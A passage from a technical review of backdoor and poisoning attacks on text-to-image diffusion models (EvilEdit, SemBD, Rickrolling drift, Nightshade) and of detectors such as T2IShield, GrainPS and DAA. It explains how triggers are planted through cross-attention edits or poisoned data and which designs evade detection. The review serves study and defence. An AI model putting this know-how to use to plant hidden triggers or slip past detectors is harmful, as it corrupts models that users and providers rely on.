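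After the plain edit, the trigger's output is close to the target's. The target's own output doesn't change because its vector doesn't overlap with the trigger's. The benign word's vector does overlap, and nothing in the formula preserves that word's meaning, so its output loses almost all of its first coordinate and overshoots in the second.

Protecting the benign word returns it almost to its old position but moves the target's own output a long way. In two dimensions, an edit can't change one word, protect a second and leave a third alone. The vectors in Stable Diffusion 1 have 768 numbers, which leaves much more room, but each protected word uses some of it, and the method doesn't guarantee that words outside the protected list will stay unchanged.

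EvilEdit needs this kind of protection when the trigger is a phrase, because "beautiful" and "cat" should keep their normal meanings when they appear separately. It therefore adds a term $\lVert W'c_p - Wc_p \rVert_2^2$ for each word $p$ in the phrase. The solution becomes

$$W' = W + W(c_{ta} - c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^\top A^{-1}, \qquad A = c_{tr}c_{tr}^\top + \sum_p c_pc_p^\top + \lambda I$$

which still has rank one. The protected words only change how the matrix measures a word's resemblance to the trigger. This can work because the text encoder gives "cat" a different vector after "beautiful" than it does alone. In Wang and colleagues' example pictures, an edit without the extra terms also disturbed "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a beautiful flower", and adding the terms fixed both.

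Wang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that the smallest value ruined the model's ordinary pictures, while the backdoor was much less sensitive to $\lambda$. Under the simple formula, lowering an already small $\lambda$ should hardly matter, but the extra terms may explain why it did. If "beautiful cat" has nearly the same vector as "cat", the matrix has to magnify a tiny difference to treat them differently, and it then magnifies the same difference in every other word. A larger $\lambda$ limits this magnification.

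### Same embedding, different reading

Unlike Rickrolling, EvilEdit leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the trigger's text embedding is no closer to the target's than before. EvilEdit instead edits the cross-attention weights so that they map the trigger's embedding to approximately the keys and values that a clean model computes for the target. The rest of the denoiser then uses these keys and values to generate an image of the target.

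Wang and colleagues checked this with "cat" as the trigger and "gun" as the target. They put both words into 80 prompt templates and plotted the value vectors from the first cross-attention layer. In the edited model, the values for "cat" lay among those for "gun", and a similar plot of the images showed the same overlap. The edit optimises for this match between values, so the first plot mostly confirms that it carries over from the trigger phrase to full sentences. The plot of the images also shows that matching keys and values is enough to change what the denoiser generates.

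Since the edit only redirects the trigger to an existing output, it can't make the model generate anything new. Orgad and colleagues saw the same limit in TIME, which worked best for things the unedited model already generated well when prompted for them (the correlation was 0.73). To use a particular picture as the target, Wang and colleagues first ran textual inversion to find a vector that produces it, then used that vector as $c_{ta}$. The search took about five minutes and the edit took one second.

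### How well EvilEdit works

Wang and colleagues compared four attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target. The personalization attack is by Huang and colleagues.

| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS on benign prompts | Time | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 100% | 0.16 | 1 second | 19 million |
| Rickrolling | 98.4% | 0.20 | 64 seconds | 123 million |
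| Personalization | 69.8% | 0.51 | 144 seconds | 860 million |
| BadT2I | 47.5% | 0.22 | 12 hours | 860 million |

EvilEdit also left the FID almost unchanged, at 16.29 compared with 16.16 for the clean model.

The perfect success rate comes from an easy test, in which all 1,000 pictures used the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat". This is almost the same text as the trigger phrase Wang and colleagues used to calculate the edit. EvilEdit did much worse in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, and one possible reason follows from the formula. In a longer prompt, the words before the trigger alter its vector, so it overlaps less with $c_{tr}$ and its output moves only part of the way to the target. The later positions also carry some of the dog's content, and the edit may move them even less. This explanation is uncertain because the two tests also used different targets and judges, and EvilEdit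 did well in the test by Lyu and colleagues.

The formula is also consistent with EvilEdit's high preservation rate in the benchmark, because the edit mainly affects vectors similar to the trigger's, so words like "bench" and "garden" still work as usual.

Several edits can share one model. Wang and colleagues planted five backdoors at once, such as "mb pen" for a llama and "bb car" for a lemon, and the backdoors still had a success rate of 99.5%, although ordinary pictures drifted further from the clean model's with each addition. But the *Hydra* experiment showed that EvilEdit does not scale to hundreds of backdoors. TIME had a similar problem when Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits together. The edits worked, but only 47% of the pictures for neighbouring prompts kept their normal appearance. All the edits have to fit into the same matrices, and each one adds unwanted shifts to every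 word that overlaps with it.

### Moving related attributes too

An edit that affects only the trigger can leave the target in a scene that doesn't suit it. If "cat" produces a zebra, "a man feeds a cat" still describes a man feeding a small pet, and the picture can look wrong. In *REDEditing*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) address this by editing related attributes together with the trigger. They ask a language model for up to 20 matching pairs, such as cats eating fish and zebras eating grass, and add each pair to the loss as a further trigger and target. A second set of terms keeps the target's own output from changing, which prevents the kind of shift shown in the last column of the two-dimensional example.

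The test of REDEditing used "cat" as the trigger and "zebra" as the target, on 100 prompts with varied contexts and ten pictures per prompt. REDEditing succeeded in 91.3% of the pictures and EvilEdit in 82.0%. REDEditing took about seven seconds, compared with five for EvilEdit. The FID on benign prompts was 25.3 for REDEditing, 45.5 for EvilEdit and 19.5 for the clean model.

The comparison probably overstates REDEditing's advantage over EvilEdit. Two other teams, including EvilEdit's own, found that EvilEdit hardly changes the FID, so an increase from 19.5 to 45.5 suggests that something in this set-up did not suit the older method. It also isn't clear how much the related attributes contribute. Adding them raised the success rate from 82.0% to 86.6%, but the same step introduced the terms that protect the target. The rest of the gain came from a scaling factor and an extra term meant to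 push the trigger's new output away from its old one.

Guo and colleagues also tested which matrices matter most:

| Matrices edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Keys and values, all layers | 91.3% |
| Values only, all layers | 85.9% |
| Keys only, all layers | 78.4% |
| Keys and values, last layer only | 32.2% |
| Keys and values, first layer only | 24.6% |

As expected, the values do more than the keys, since they determine what a token contributes to the picture. It is harder to explain why changing the keys alone is nearly as effective, because the token's value would still be a cat's. Perhaps changing the keys of the trigger and its attributes draws attention to other positions whose values the prompt has already altered, but Guo and colleagues did not test this. TIME reported a similar ranking for the full edit. Changing both matrices carried over to related prompts in 67.8% of pictures,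 compared with 59.8% for changing only the values.

The low success rates for single layers show that the link must be present in many layers at once. If only one layer maps "cat" to "zebra", the others still steer the image toward a cat.

### From a fixed phrase to a region of meaning

EvilEdit calculates its change from one phrase. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces SemBD, which uses a whole situation as the trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, however the user words it. One of its targets is an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

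The loss has the same form as before, but with several versions of the trigger. Eleven paraphrases, including "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard", all have to give the target's keys and values. A second group of terms covers fragments of these sentences, which have to keep their old output:

$$\sum_{i} \lVert W'c_{tr}^{(i)} - Wc_{ta} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{reg}} \sum_j \lVert W'c_{\text{reg}}^{(j)} - Wc_{\text{reg}}^{(j)} \rVert_2^2$$

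Chen and colleagues minimise this with 800 steps of gradient descent instead of a formula. The fragments serve the same purpose as the protected words in EvilEdit. Including them reduced how often incomplete versions of the trigger activated the backdoor, from 78% to 3% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 81% to 6% on SDXL, a larger model.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack succeeded with all 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5, and on SDXL its success rate averaged 99.8% over six training runs. The success rate was low or unstable when training used only a few paraphrases, so the edit seems to need several examples to cover the space between them. The broader trigger changed benign pictures more than EvilEdit did (an LPIPS of 0.33 from the clean model's pictures, compared with 0.19). Chen and colleagues report that this kind of trigger is generally harder for existing detectors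 to catch than fixed words.

To find the edges of the trigger region, they removed or changed parts of the situation and counted how often the target still appeared.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| No cat | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No chase | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No butterfly | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No yard | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Similar situation, such as a dog chasing the butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
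| Unrelated | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The backdoor usually activates only when a prompt describes the complete situation, but on SDXL more than a third of the prompts without a cat still activated it. Distance from the trigger doesn't fully explain this, because SDXL prompts without the chase were closer to the trigger in CLIP's space than those without the cat, yet activated the backdoor much less often. Which prompts activate it probably depends partly on which fragments the training happened to protect.

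Chen and colleagues explain the generalisation with a bound. If two prompts have text embeddings that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their keys differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of the key projection, and likewise for the values. This holds for any projection matrix, edited or not. The edit does not need to encode the similarity between "kitty" and "cat", because the text encoder already gives them similar vectors.

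It is less certain that the trigger is a meaning rather than a loose collection of words. All twelve paraphrases that Chen and colleagues list contain the word "butterfly", and of all the single omissions, removing the butterfly stopped the backdoor most reliably. A prompt in which the butterfly chases the cat would be a better test because it keeps the words but changes the situation. Their test categories do not include one.

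## Which ordinary words change along with the trigger?

SemBD widens its trigger on purpose, but a backdoor can also change words that the attacker never chose. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (February 2026), Shenyang Chen and Liuwan Zhu used Rickrolling's attribute attack to retrain the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that the character "6" would add a black-and-white style. Afterwards, the ordinary words for that style no longer worked properly, and the benign prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a cat in colour.

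The damaged words here lie near the target. Words near the trigger can cause a different problem, by activating the backdoor themselves.

### Measuring the drift

Chen and Zhu compare the text embeddings that the clean and the backdoored encoder produce for the same prompt $x$. The difference between them is the drift vector:

$$\Delta f(x) = f_{\text{bd}}(x) - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

The semantic drift score measures how far the embedding has turned:

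$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\bigl(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\bigr)$$

It is zero when both embeddings point the same way. Two more measures describe the surroundings of a prompt $x_0$. Small edits, such as changing "black and white photo" to "grayscale photo", give a set of $M$ neighbours $x_i$. The local sensitivity is then

$$g(x_0) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\lVert \Delta f(x_i) - \Delta f(x_0)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_{\text{clean}}(x_i) - f_{\text{clean}}(x_0)\rVert_2 + \varepsilon}$$

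where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a whole neighbourhood moved together, $g$ would be zero however far it moved. A high value means that prompts which used to be close together have drifted in different ways.

The last measure takes the differences $\Delta f(x_i) - \Delta f(x_0)$ as the rows of a matrix with singular values $s_j$, and calculates what share of their variation lies in the top $k$ directions:

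$$\mathrm{EVR@}k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

With $k = 2$, a value near one means that two directions account for almost all the variation. Both measures were higher around black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones, so the backdoor had distorted that neighbourhood more strongly, and mostly along a few directions.

### Why the neighbours might move more than the target

Rickrolling's training pulls triggered captions towards the target and holds benign captions in place. Chen and Zhu argue that the target itself should hardly move under these two pressures, while the prompts around it have to make room for the triggered captions. For a neighbour $x$ close to the target $x_0$, their approximation is

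$$\Delta f(x) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\,(x - x_0)$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the drift at the target. (The prompt has to stand for its input vectors here, since nobody can take a derivative with respect to words.) If the target stays put, the first term is close to zero and the second term decides where a neighbour goes. A neighbour that differs from the target in one of the distorted directions moves a long way, and another at the same distance may hardly move.

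This approximation holds for any smooth change to an encoder. It does not explain why $J$ should be large near the target, so that claim depends on the argument about making room and on the measurements. The opening example is also a slight problem for the theory, because the failed prompt contains the target phrase itself.

A related attack on an image encoder, which targeted the lorikeet (a kind of parrot), provides better support. The encoder's representations of pictures of other birds shifted slightly more than those of lorikeets, and those of unrelated pictures shifted least. But this encoder processes pictures and was trained differently, so the result is only an analogy for what happens to words.

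### Black-and-white photos, blur and dogs

To test the text encoder, Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects, such as "a woman" and "a lake", with six descriptions of the target style, such as "monochrome photo", to make 120 prompts. Another 120 prompts with neutral descriptions, such as "studio photo", served as controls. For an attack with a dog as the target, the related prompts used 20 dog words, including "a puppy" and "a husky". None of these prompts contained the trigger.

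The clean and backdoored models generated an image for each prompt from the same starting noise, and an unmodified CLIP model scored how well each image matched its prompt. A Welch's t-test then compared the change in score from the clean to the backdoored model for related prompts with the change for controls. A negative $t$ means that scores fell more for related prompts than for controls.

| Target | Mean drift of related prompts, relative to controls | Change in image-text match, compared with controls |
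|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times | $t = -3.61$, $p < 0.001$ |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times | – |
| Dog | 1.50 times | $t = 0.21$, $p = 0.83$ |

The controls barely drifted, so even a ratio of nine could mean a modest shift. The picture scores are more informative. For some black-and-white prompts, the score fell by 0.10, about a third of its usual value, while the scores for the controls hardly changed.

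Chen and Zhu also fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captions, but they tested it only on general prompts, so it is unclear how much of the damage to "grayscale" and "monochrome" comes from the backdoor and how much any retraining would cause.

For the dog attack, they suggest that the average hides serious failures on a few prompts. The evidence for this is thin. At the worst 5% of prompts, the loss was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for controls, but at the worst 1% the controls did slightly worse.

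### Why the usual tests miss the damage

Struppek and colleagues found that benign prompts kept a similarity of 0.98 to their old embeddings, but they measured this on 10,000 captions from a general collection, few of which would have asked for a black-and-white photo. If one caption in a hundred did, and each of those lost 0.10 in picture score, the overall average would fall by only 0.001. Their photo-labelling test would also miss the problem, because its labels name objects and an encoder can pass without representing the meaning of "grayscale" at all.

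Styles may be more fragile than objects because many prompts share them. Making a boat black-and-white and making a face black-and-white probably shift the embedding in similar directions, so a distortion along that direction affects both. The words for dogs may occupy a small region of their own. Consistent with this, Chen and Zhu found that a few directions dominated the black-and-white drift in successive layers of the encoder, while the drift from the dog attack was spread over more directions. However, they tested only two styles and one object, and black-and-white differs more from blur than blur does from the dog.

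Textual inversion caused almost no such damage. When a new token carried the black-and-white style, the picture scores of both related prompts and controls barely changed, apart from rare outliers. This is expected because the method trains only the new token's input vector. The embeddings of other prompts can't change, so the outliers probably have some other cause.

### Switching off the trigger

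Some repairs make the trigger act like an empty prompt. Chen and Zhu argue that this may not restore the geometry around the target. If the edit changes only how the encoder treats the trigger, every benign prompt keeps the embedding it had in the backdoored model. The trigger character "6" would no longer activate the backdoor, but "a black and white photo of a cat" might still produce a colour image.

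The reasoning is sound for an edit that narrow, but they did not test it, which would have meant repairing a backdoored encoder and measuring the drift again. They propose retraining the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts. Anyone who has the clean encoder could use it instead, so the proposal mainly makes sense for an encoder that also contains changes worth keeping.

### When an ordinary word is the trigger

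*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses an ordinary word, such as "dog", instead of a hidden trigger. Every prompt containing that word is meant to produce something else, such as a cat. The attacker can add pictures and captions to the training data but has no access to the training itself. The researchers released the method as a tool that artists can use to discourage companies from training on their work without permission.

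A Nightshade picture still looks like a dog to a person and has a caption about a dog, but slight changes to its pixels give it the features of a cat in the compressed form that the denoiser learns from. The poisoned pictures all change the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary pictures of dogs vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

Shan and colleagues tried the attack on four models, including Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. About 50 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. A simpler version, with openly mislabelled pictures, needed 500 to 1,000. The success measure is lenient because it counts any generated picture that a classifier doesn't recognise as the requested concept, so a badly deformed dog could count even if it looked nothing like a cat.

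*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable outside test, in which Nightshade made a model reproduce one fixed picture of a cat even when the prompt asked for a dog playing in a pool. When the targets were varied cat pictures, the attack either failed or spoiled the image quality. Shan and colleagues also used varied targets, but they report success rates of about 90% for prompts such as "A dog in Amazon rainforest". Part of the disagreement may come from Shan and colleagues' lenient measure, under which many spoiled pictures would count as successes.

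### Why a hundred pictures can be enough

Image models train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share of them show any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetics, "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. More than 92% of the nouns appear in less than 0.04% each, and over 92% are linked to less than 0.2% of the data even when captions with related words are included. Shan and colleagues call this "concept sparsity". To change "dog", an attacker only has to overcome the influence of the clean examples of dogs and similar animals. In models trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of related clean ones and averaged 2% of it.

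Sparsity in the original training data can't be the whole explanation. The models trained from scratch were trained on an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept, and the pre-trained ones on about 986,000. Yet the simple attack needed only slightly more poison for the pre-trained models. Its success rate was 85% with 750 mislabelled pictures in those models, compared with 77% with 500 in the models trained from scratch.

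The ratio of poisoned to clean images in the new training data probably matters more. Shan and colleagues updated the pre-trained models with 100,000 clean images, of which only about 100 would have had "dog" in the caption. With 100 poisoned dog images added, the model therefore sees similar numbers of poisoned and clean ones, and it no longer trains on the earlier 986,000.

The same arithmetic suggests a simpler cause for the drift in Rickrolling. An attribute attack runs for 200 steps with 128 benign captions each, or 25,600 in total. If 0.1% of captions mention a dog, only about 26 of these would, and a phrase like "grayscale photo" could be much rarer. The training would then have very few examples to keep the meanings of such words from changing. An easy test would be to add captions that mention black-and-white images to the benign set and measure the drift again.

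### Did Nightshade change the text encoder?

Chen and Zhu list Nightshade among the encoder-side attacks and report a drift score for it, but Shan and colleagues never say that they trained the text encoder. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a 2024 follow-up by Ding, Li and colleagues from the same group, states that the text encoder stays fixed during both training from scratch and fine-tuning. In that case, the drift score of every prompt is zero. The embedding of "dog" does not change, but the denoiser has learned to respond to it with a cat, which makes Nightshade a denoiser-side backdoor.

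Chen and Zhu measured drift in their own version of the attack, which used 100 openly mislabelled pictures of pets. They do not specify which parts of the model they trained, but they must have trained the text encoder, because its embeddings could not have moved otherwise. Prompts about dogs drifted most, prompts about cats drifted less, and controls hardly drifted. The picture scores for cat prompts also fell. These results are evidence about what mislabelled data does when the text encoder is trained on it, but they provide little evidence about Nightshade as its inventors ran it.

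### How the damage spreads to other words

Shan and colleagues found that when the word "dog" is poisoned, related words change too, so users can't avoid the problem by typing "puppy". They poisoned one concept at a time in SDXL and grouped other concepts by their distance from it in CLIP's text space, where synonyms are usually less than 4.8 apart. The table shows how often pictures of these other concepts failed.

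| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts, on average | Failures, 100 poisoned pictures | 200 pictures | 300 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no effect, because clean models also fail up to 8% of the time. Poisoning affects a few dozen related words and leaves the great majority unchanged. A fixed text encoder is enough to explain this pattern because it gives related words similar vectors, as when BadT2I turned a puppy into a kitten.

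Distance in the text encoder doesn't fully explain which words change. Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed the pictures for "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist, although CLIP places the two phrases far apart. Shan and colleagues repeated this with 195 artists, poisoning the style each is known for and then asking for a painting by the artist without naming the style. With 200 poisoned pictures, 92% of the SDXL images failed. The denoiser presumably learned about Picasso from cubist pictures, for example, and may use many of the same weights for "Picasso" and "cubism".

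The failure rate for nearby concepts rose by up to 11 percentage points when the poisoned captions came from the whole neighbourhood of a concept and did not have to contain the exact word.

The simple version of the attack damaged styles more easily than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture and an object only part of it. The result for black-and-white prompts was similar, although the style in that case was the target rather than the word under attack.

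### Poisoning many words at once

The effects of two poisoned words can combine in one image. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" to produce cats and "fantasy art" to produce impressionism, a prompt with both gave a cat in a roughly impressionist style. With hundreds of poisoned words, the whole model broke down. In SDXL, with 100 poisoned pictures per word, the FID rose from 15.0 to 28.5 with 100 poisoned words and to 47.4 with 500. A model that outputs random noise scores 49.4. Even "seashell", an unpoisoned word far from most others, produced something like noise.

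Ding and colleagues studied this collapse, called implosion, in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They kept the training set at 50,000 pictures and used 40 poisoned ones per concept. The table gives the share of images that matched their prompt. An image counts as a match if it passes a CLIP threshold that 90% of the clean model's images pass.

| Poisoned concepts | Mislabelled pictures: poisoned concepts | Mislabelled pictures: other concepts | Nightshade pictures: poisoned concepts | Nightshade pictures: other concepts |
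|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.8% | 65.6% | 81.0% | 71.7% |
| 250 | 42.7% | 43.5% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| 500 | 37.4% | 34.0% | 58.4% | 54.8% |

Unpoisoned concepts did about as badly as the poisoned ones. Their attention maps, which normally show the outline of the object, turned into scattered noise. Further training on clean data helped only partly. In a model with 500 concepts poisoned with Nightshade, training on 30,000 clean pictures raised the overall share of matching images from 57% to 73%.

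To explain the collapse, Ding and colleagues define an alignment difficulty for each picture $x$ with caption $y$:

$$AD(x,y) = \alpha\, D(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, D_s(x,y)$$

The first term is the mismatch between picture and caption. The second compares the picture's distances to other pictures with the caption's distances to other captions, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. They prove that the difficulty of the training set rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They then conjecture that above some level no practical model can learn the contradictory pairs, and that the model instead settles on a blend that matches nothing.

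The measure does not predict the damage very well across the two kinds of poison. A hundred mislabelled concepts gave a difficulty of 0.470 and 65% matching images, while 500 Nightshade concepts gave a slightly lower difficulty, 0.465, but only 57% matching images. This is probably because the distances were calculated with CLIP, which is not very sensitive to Nightshade's changes to the pixels. The amount of poison also rose with the number of concepts, reaching 40% of the training data at 500 concepts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of many conflicting words from that of a lot of bad data.

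Wang and colleagues planted 500 Hydra backdoors in one model with little harm to benign prompts, so a large number of links does not necessarily cause a collapse. Those backdoors used separate trigger words, whereas Nightshade's training data pairs the same word, in the same kind of caption, with both its old meaning and a new one.

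## What does a trigger do inside the denoiser while an image forms?

A triggered prompt changes the activity inside the denoiser, and researchers have built detectors that try to recognise these changes. They check one prompt at a time, which suits people who run a downloaded model but cannot retrain it. The detectors also provide evidence about how triggers work, because a detector based on a particular change can succeed only if triggers reliably cause it.

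Most tests mix equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. A detector that flagged every prompt in a balanced test would have an F1 score of 66.7%. The F1 score depends on the threshold for flagging a prompt. The AUROC, which does not depend on that threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

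### When the attention maps look alike

In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the first detector for triggered prompts in text-to-image models. They averaged each token's attention map over all 50 denoising steps. In a clean generation, each word's map follows that word's content. When the prompt contained a trigger from Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, the maps of the other words took on the shape of the trigger's map. They call this the assimilation phenomenon and suggest that a trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own picture.

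In Rickrolling, the similar output vectors are enough to explain the similar attention maps, since similar vectors have similar keys and get similar scores at each image position. VillanDiffusion keeps the text encoder frozen, so the words still have different vectors. Their attention maps share a shape but differ in strength, which makes backdoored prompts harder to tell from benign ones.

T2IShield has two ways to measure the resemblance. The simpler one, Frobenius norm threshold truncation (FTT), calculates how far the maps are from their average:

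$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M^{(i)} - \bar M \rVert_F$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token $i$, $\bar M$ is the average map, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. When the maps are alike, $F$ is small, and T2IShield flags any prompt whose $F$ is below 2.5.

FTT measures only how much the maps differ, while covariance discriminative analysis (CDA) also uses the pattern of the differences. CDA reduces each map to 20 numbers and calculates how these numbers vary together across the tokens, which gives a covariance matrix. It then takes the logarithm of the matrix so that straight-line distances between matrices become meaningful. A linear classifier trained on 3,000 benign and 3,000 triggered prompts labels the result as benign or triggered.

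Wang and colleagues tested FTT and CDA on triggers and targets not used for training. FTT had an F1 score of 95.0% for Rickrolling and 78.0% for VillanDiffusion. CDA was more even, with 90.8% and 86.9%. FTT's main weakness was false alarms, since a third of the prompts it flagged in the VillanDiffusion test were benign. Each calculation takes about ten milliseconds, but it runs only after the model has finished the image.

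To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, T2IShield generates a picture from the first half of the prompt and compares it with the original picture. If the two are similar enough, the trigger should be in that half. Otherwise T2IShield tests the second half, and if neither matches, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. It keeps halving the matching part until one token is left, which its repair step can edit out of the model. The search had an F1 score of 86.4% and took about 39 seconds per prompt, compared with 14 seconds to generate one picture.

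### Backdoors that change only one object

T2IShield and UFID, a detector by Guan and colleagues, both assume that the trigger dominates the image, so the other words hardly matter. UFID generates several pictures from variations of a prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures stay alike. The assumption is reasonable when the target is a fixed image. It fails when the trigger changes only one object, for example when a prompt for a cat walking among people produces a zebra walking among people.

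*Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (2025) distinguishes universal backdoors, which override the whole prompt, from class-specific ones, which replace one kind of object. Xu, Zhong and colleagues found no assimilation in two class-specific attacks, EvilEdit and the personalization attack by Huang and colleagues. The attention maps looked like those of a clean prompt, except that the map for "beautiful cat" covered a zebra. In their tests, T2IShield's F1 score was 87.7% for Rickrolling but 36.0% for EvilEdit and 20.4% for personalization. UFID did even worse on both class-specific attacks.

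T2IShield's search for the trigger had an F1 score of zero on EvilEdit, where the trigger "beautiful cat" produces a zebra. One reason is that half a prompt describes only part of the scene, so its image differs from the original even if it still contains the zebra. Another is that the search narrows the prompt down to a single token, and neither "beautiful" nor "cat" should produce a zebra on its own.

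Zhai, Li and colleagues tested the dominance assumption more directly in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025). They masked one ordinary word in a triggered prompt and measured the change in the share of the denoiser's neurons whose output exceeded a set level. Masking the word made almost no difference with the Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion attacks. The share changed with BadT2I and EvilEdit, so the ordinary words were still contributing to the picture.

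The detector that Xu and colleagues propose, GrainPS, therefore measures the effect of each word on one object at a time. It pairs every word $w$ in the prompt with every object word $o$ and calculates a score for each pair:

$$SA(w,o) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \cos\bigl(W_\ell c_{wo},\, W_\ell c_o\bigr) - \cos\bigl(f(wo),\, f(o)\bigr)$$

In this formula, $c_{wo}$ and $c_o$ are the text embeddings of the pair and of the object word alone, and $W_\ell$ stands for the key and value projections in layer $\ell$. The function $f$ gives the vector that BERT, a separate language model, assigns to a text. "Beautiful cat" should have nearly the same keys and values as "cat". In a model with an EvilEdit backdoor, it has the keys and values of a zebra, so the first term drops.

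The second term prevents some false alarms. "Motorcycle store" means something different from "store", so the pair has a low similarity even in a clean model. BERT also gives it a low similarity, so subtracting one from the other brings the score back to a normal level. GrainPS flags a word when it pushes enough pairs below a threshold, which Xu and colleagues derived from 1,000 benign prompts. A pair of neighbouring words counts double.

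GrainPS flags a particular word, so it locates the trigger as it detects the backdoor. Its F1 score was 96.7% for Rickrolling, 93.1% for VillanDiffusion and 88.4% for personalization. For EvilEdit, it was 86.9% in the main results and 83.6% in a later comparison in the same study.

GrainPS can find these triggers before any image exists, because it uses only the keys and values. This makes sense for EvilEdit, which changes only the matrices that compute them. The method may work less well on BadT2I, which could store part of the link elsewhere in the denoiser. A trigger can also add a patch without changing the keys and values of any object word. Xu and colleagues did not test BadT2I, patches or styles.

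### How attention changes from step to step

T2IShield averages the attention maps over the whole generation, which hides any difference in timing. A later paper from the same team, *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared each map with the one from the next step. The end token's map changed faster than the other tokens' maps in benign prompts, but more slowly in triggered ones.

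Wang and colleagues propose that the end token summarises the prompt. During normal generation, attention moves from this summary to the individual words, but a trigger keeps it on the summary for longer. This fits the earlier finding about the single end token. The end token seems to be special, because detection became much worse when they used the start token instead. They did not test whether the slower shift in attention helps to produce the target or is only a side effect.

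The simpler version of their detector, DAA-I, adds up the difference in speed over a few early steps:

$$\text{DAA-I} = \sum_{t}\Bigl(\lVert M_{\text{end}}^{t+1} - M_{\text{end}}^{t}\rVert_F - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i \neq \text{end}} \lVert M_i^{t+1} - M_i^{t}\rVert_F\Bigr)$$

Here $t$ counts the generation steps, starting from pure noise. The detector flags a prompt if the sum is at or below a threshold close to zero.

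A second version, DAA-S, also takes into account how similar the maps are to each other. It gives each token a number that changes according to

$$\dot X = FX + cAX$$

where $X$ lists the numbers for all the tokens. The matrix $F$ makes each number decay, $A$ pulls together the numbers of tokens with similar maps, and $c$ sets the strength of this pull. DAA-S then compares the end token's number with the others in the same way as before. Wang and colleagues prove that this system always settles down, but this follows from the negative decay rates they chose. The proof is about their equation and gives no information about the denoiser.

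DAA-S had an AUROC above 99% for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion and 80.2% for EvilEdit, compared with 57.1% for FTT on EvilEdit. For BadT2I with objects as targets, the AUROC of DAA-S was 61.3%, little better than guessing, and its F1 score was 60.5%, lower than if it had flagged every prompt.

Averaged over five attacks, DAA-S had an F1 score of 79.5%, compared with 41.5% for FTT. This gap exaggerates the improvement, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold for DAA-S using other backdoors planted with the same five attacks, while FTT kept its old threshold of 2.5. The average AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 87.7% for DAA-S and 80.0% for FTT. The gain in speed is clearer, since both new versions need only the first few denoising steps and took about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.2 seconds for FTT.

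### The first step

Zhai and colleagues used the same masking test to find out when a trigger acts. At each denoising step, they compared the effect of masking the trigger with that of masking an ordinary word in a benign prompt. Masking the trigger had the larger effect, especially in the earliest steps.

They then switched between a triggered prompt and the same prompt without the trigger partway through a 50-step generation. In their examples, the starting prompt determined whether the target appeared, even when the other prompt guided most of the steps. This held for Rickrolling and for BadT2I's image patch. The examples are few, but they are better evidence of cause and effect than an attention map, because the researchers changed the prompt and observed the result.

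This fits with a theorem in the same paper. For an ideally trained model, the difference between the noise predictions for two text embeddings $c$ and $c'$ has the bound

$$\lVert \epsilon(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,t,c') \rVert_2 \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)\right)$$

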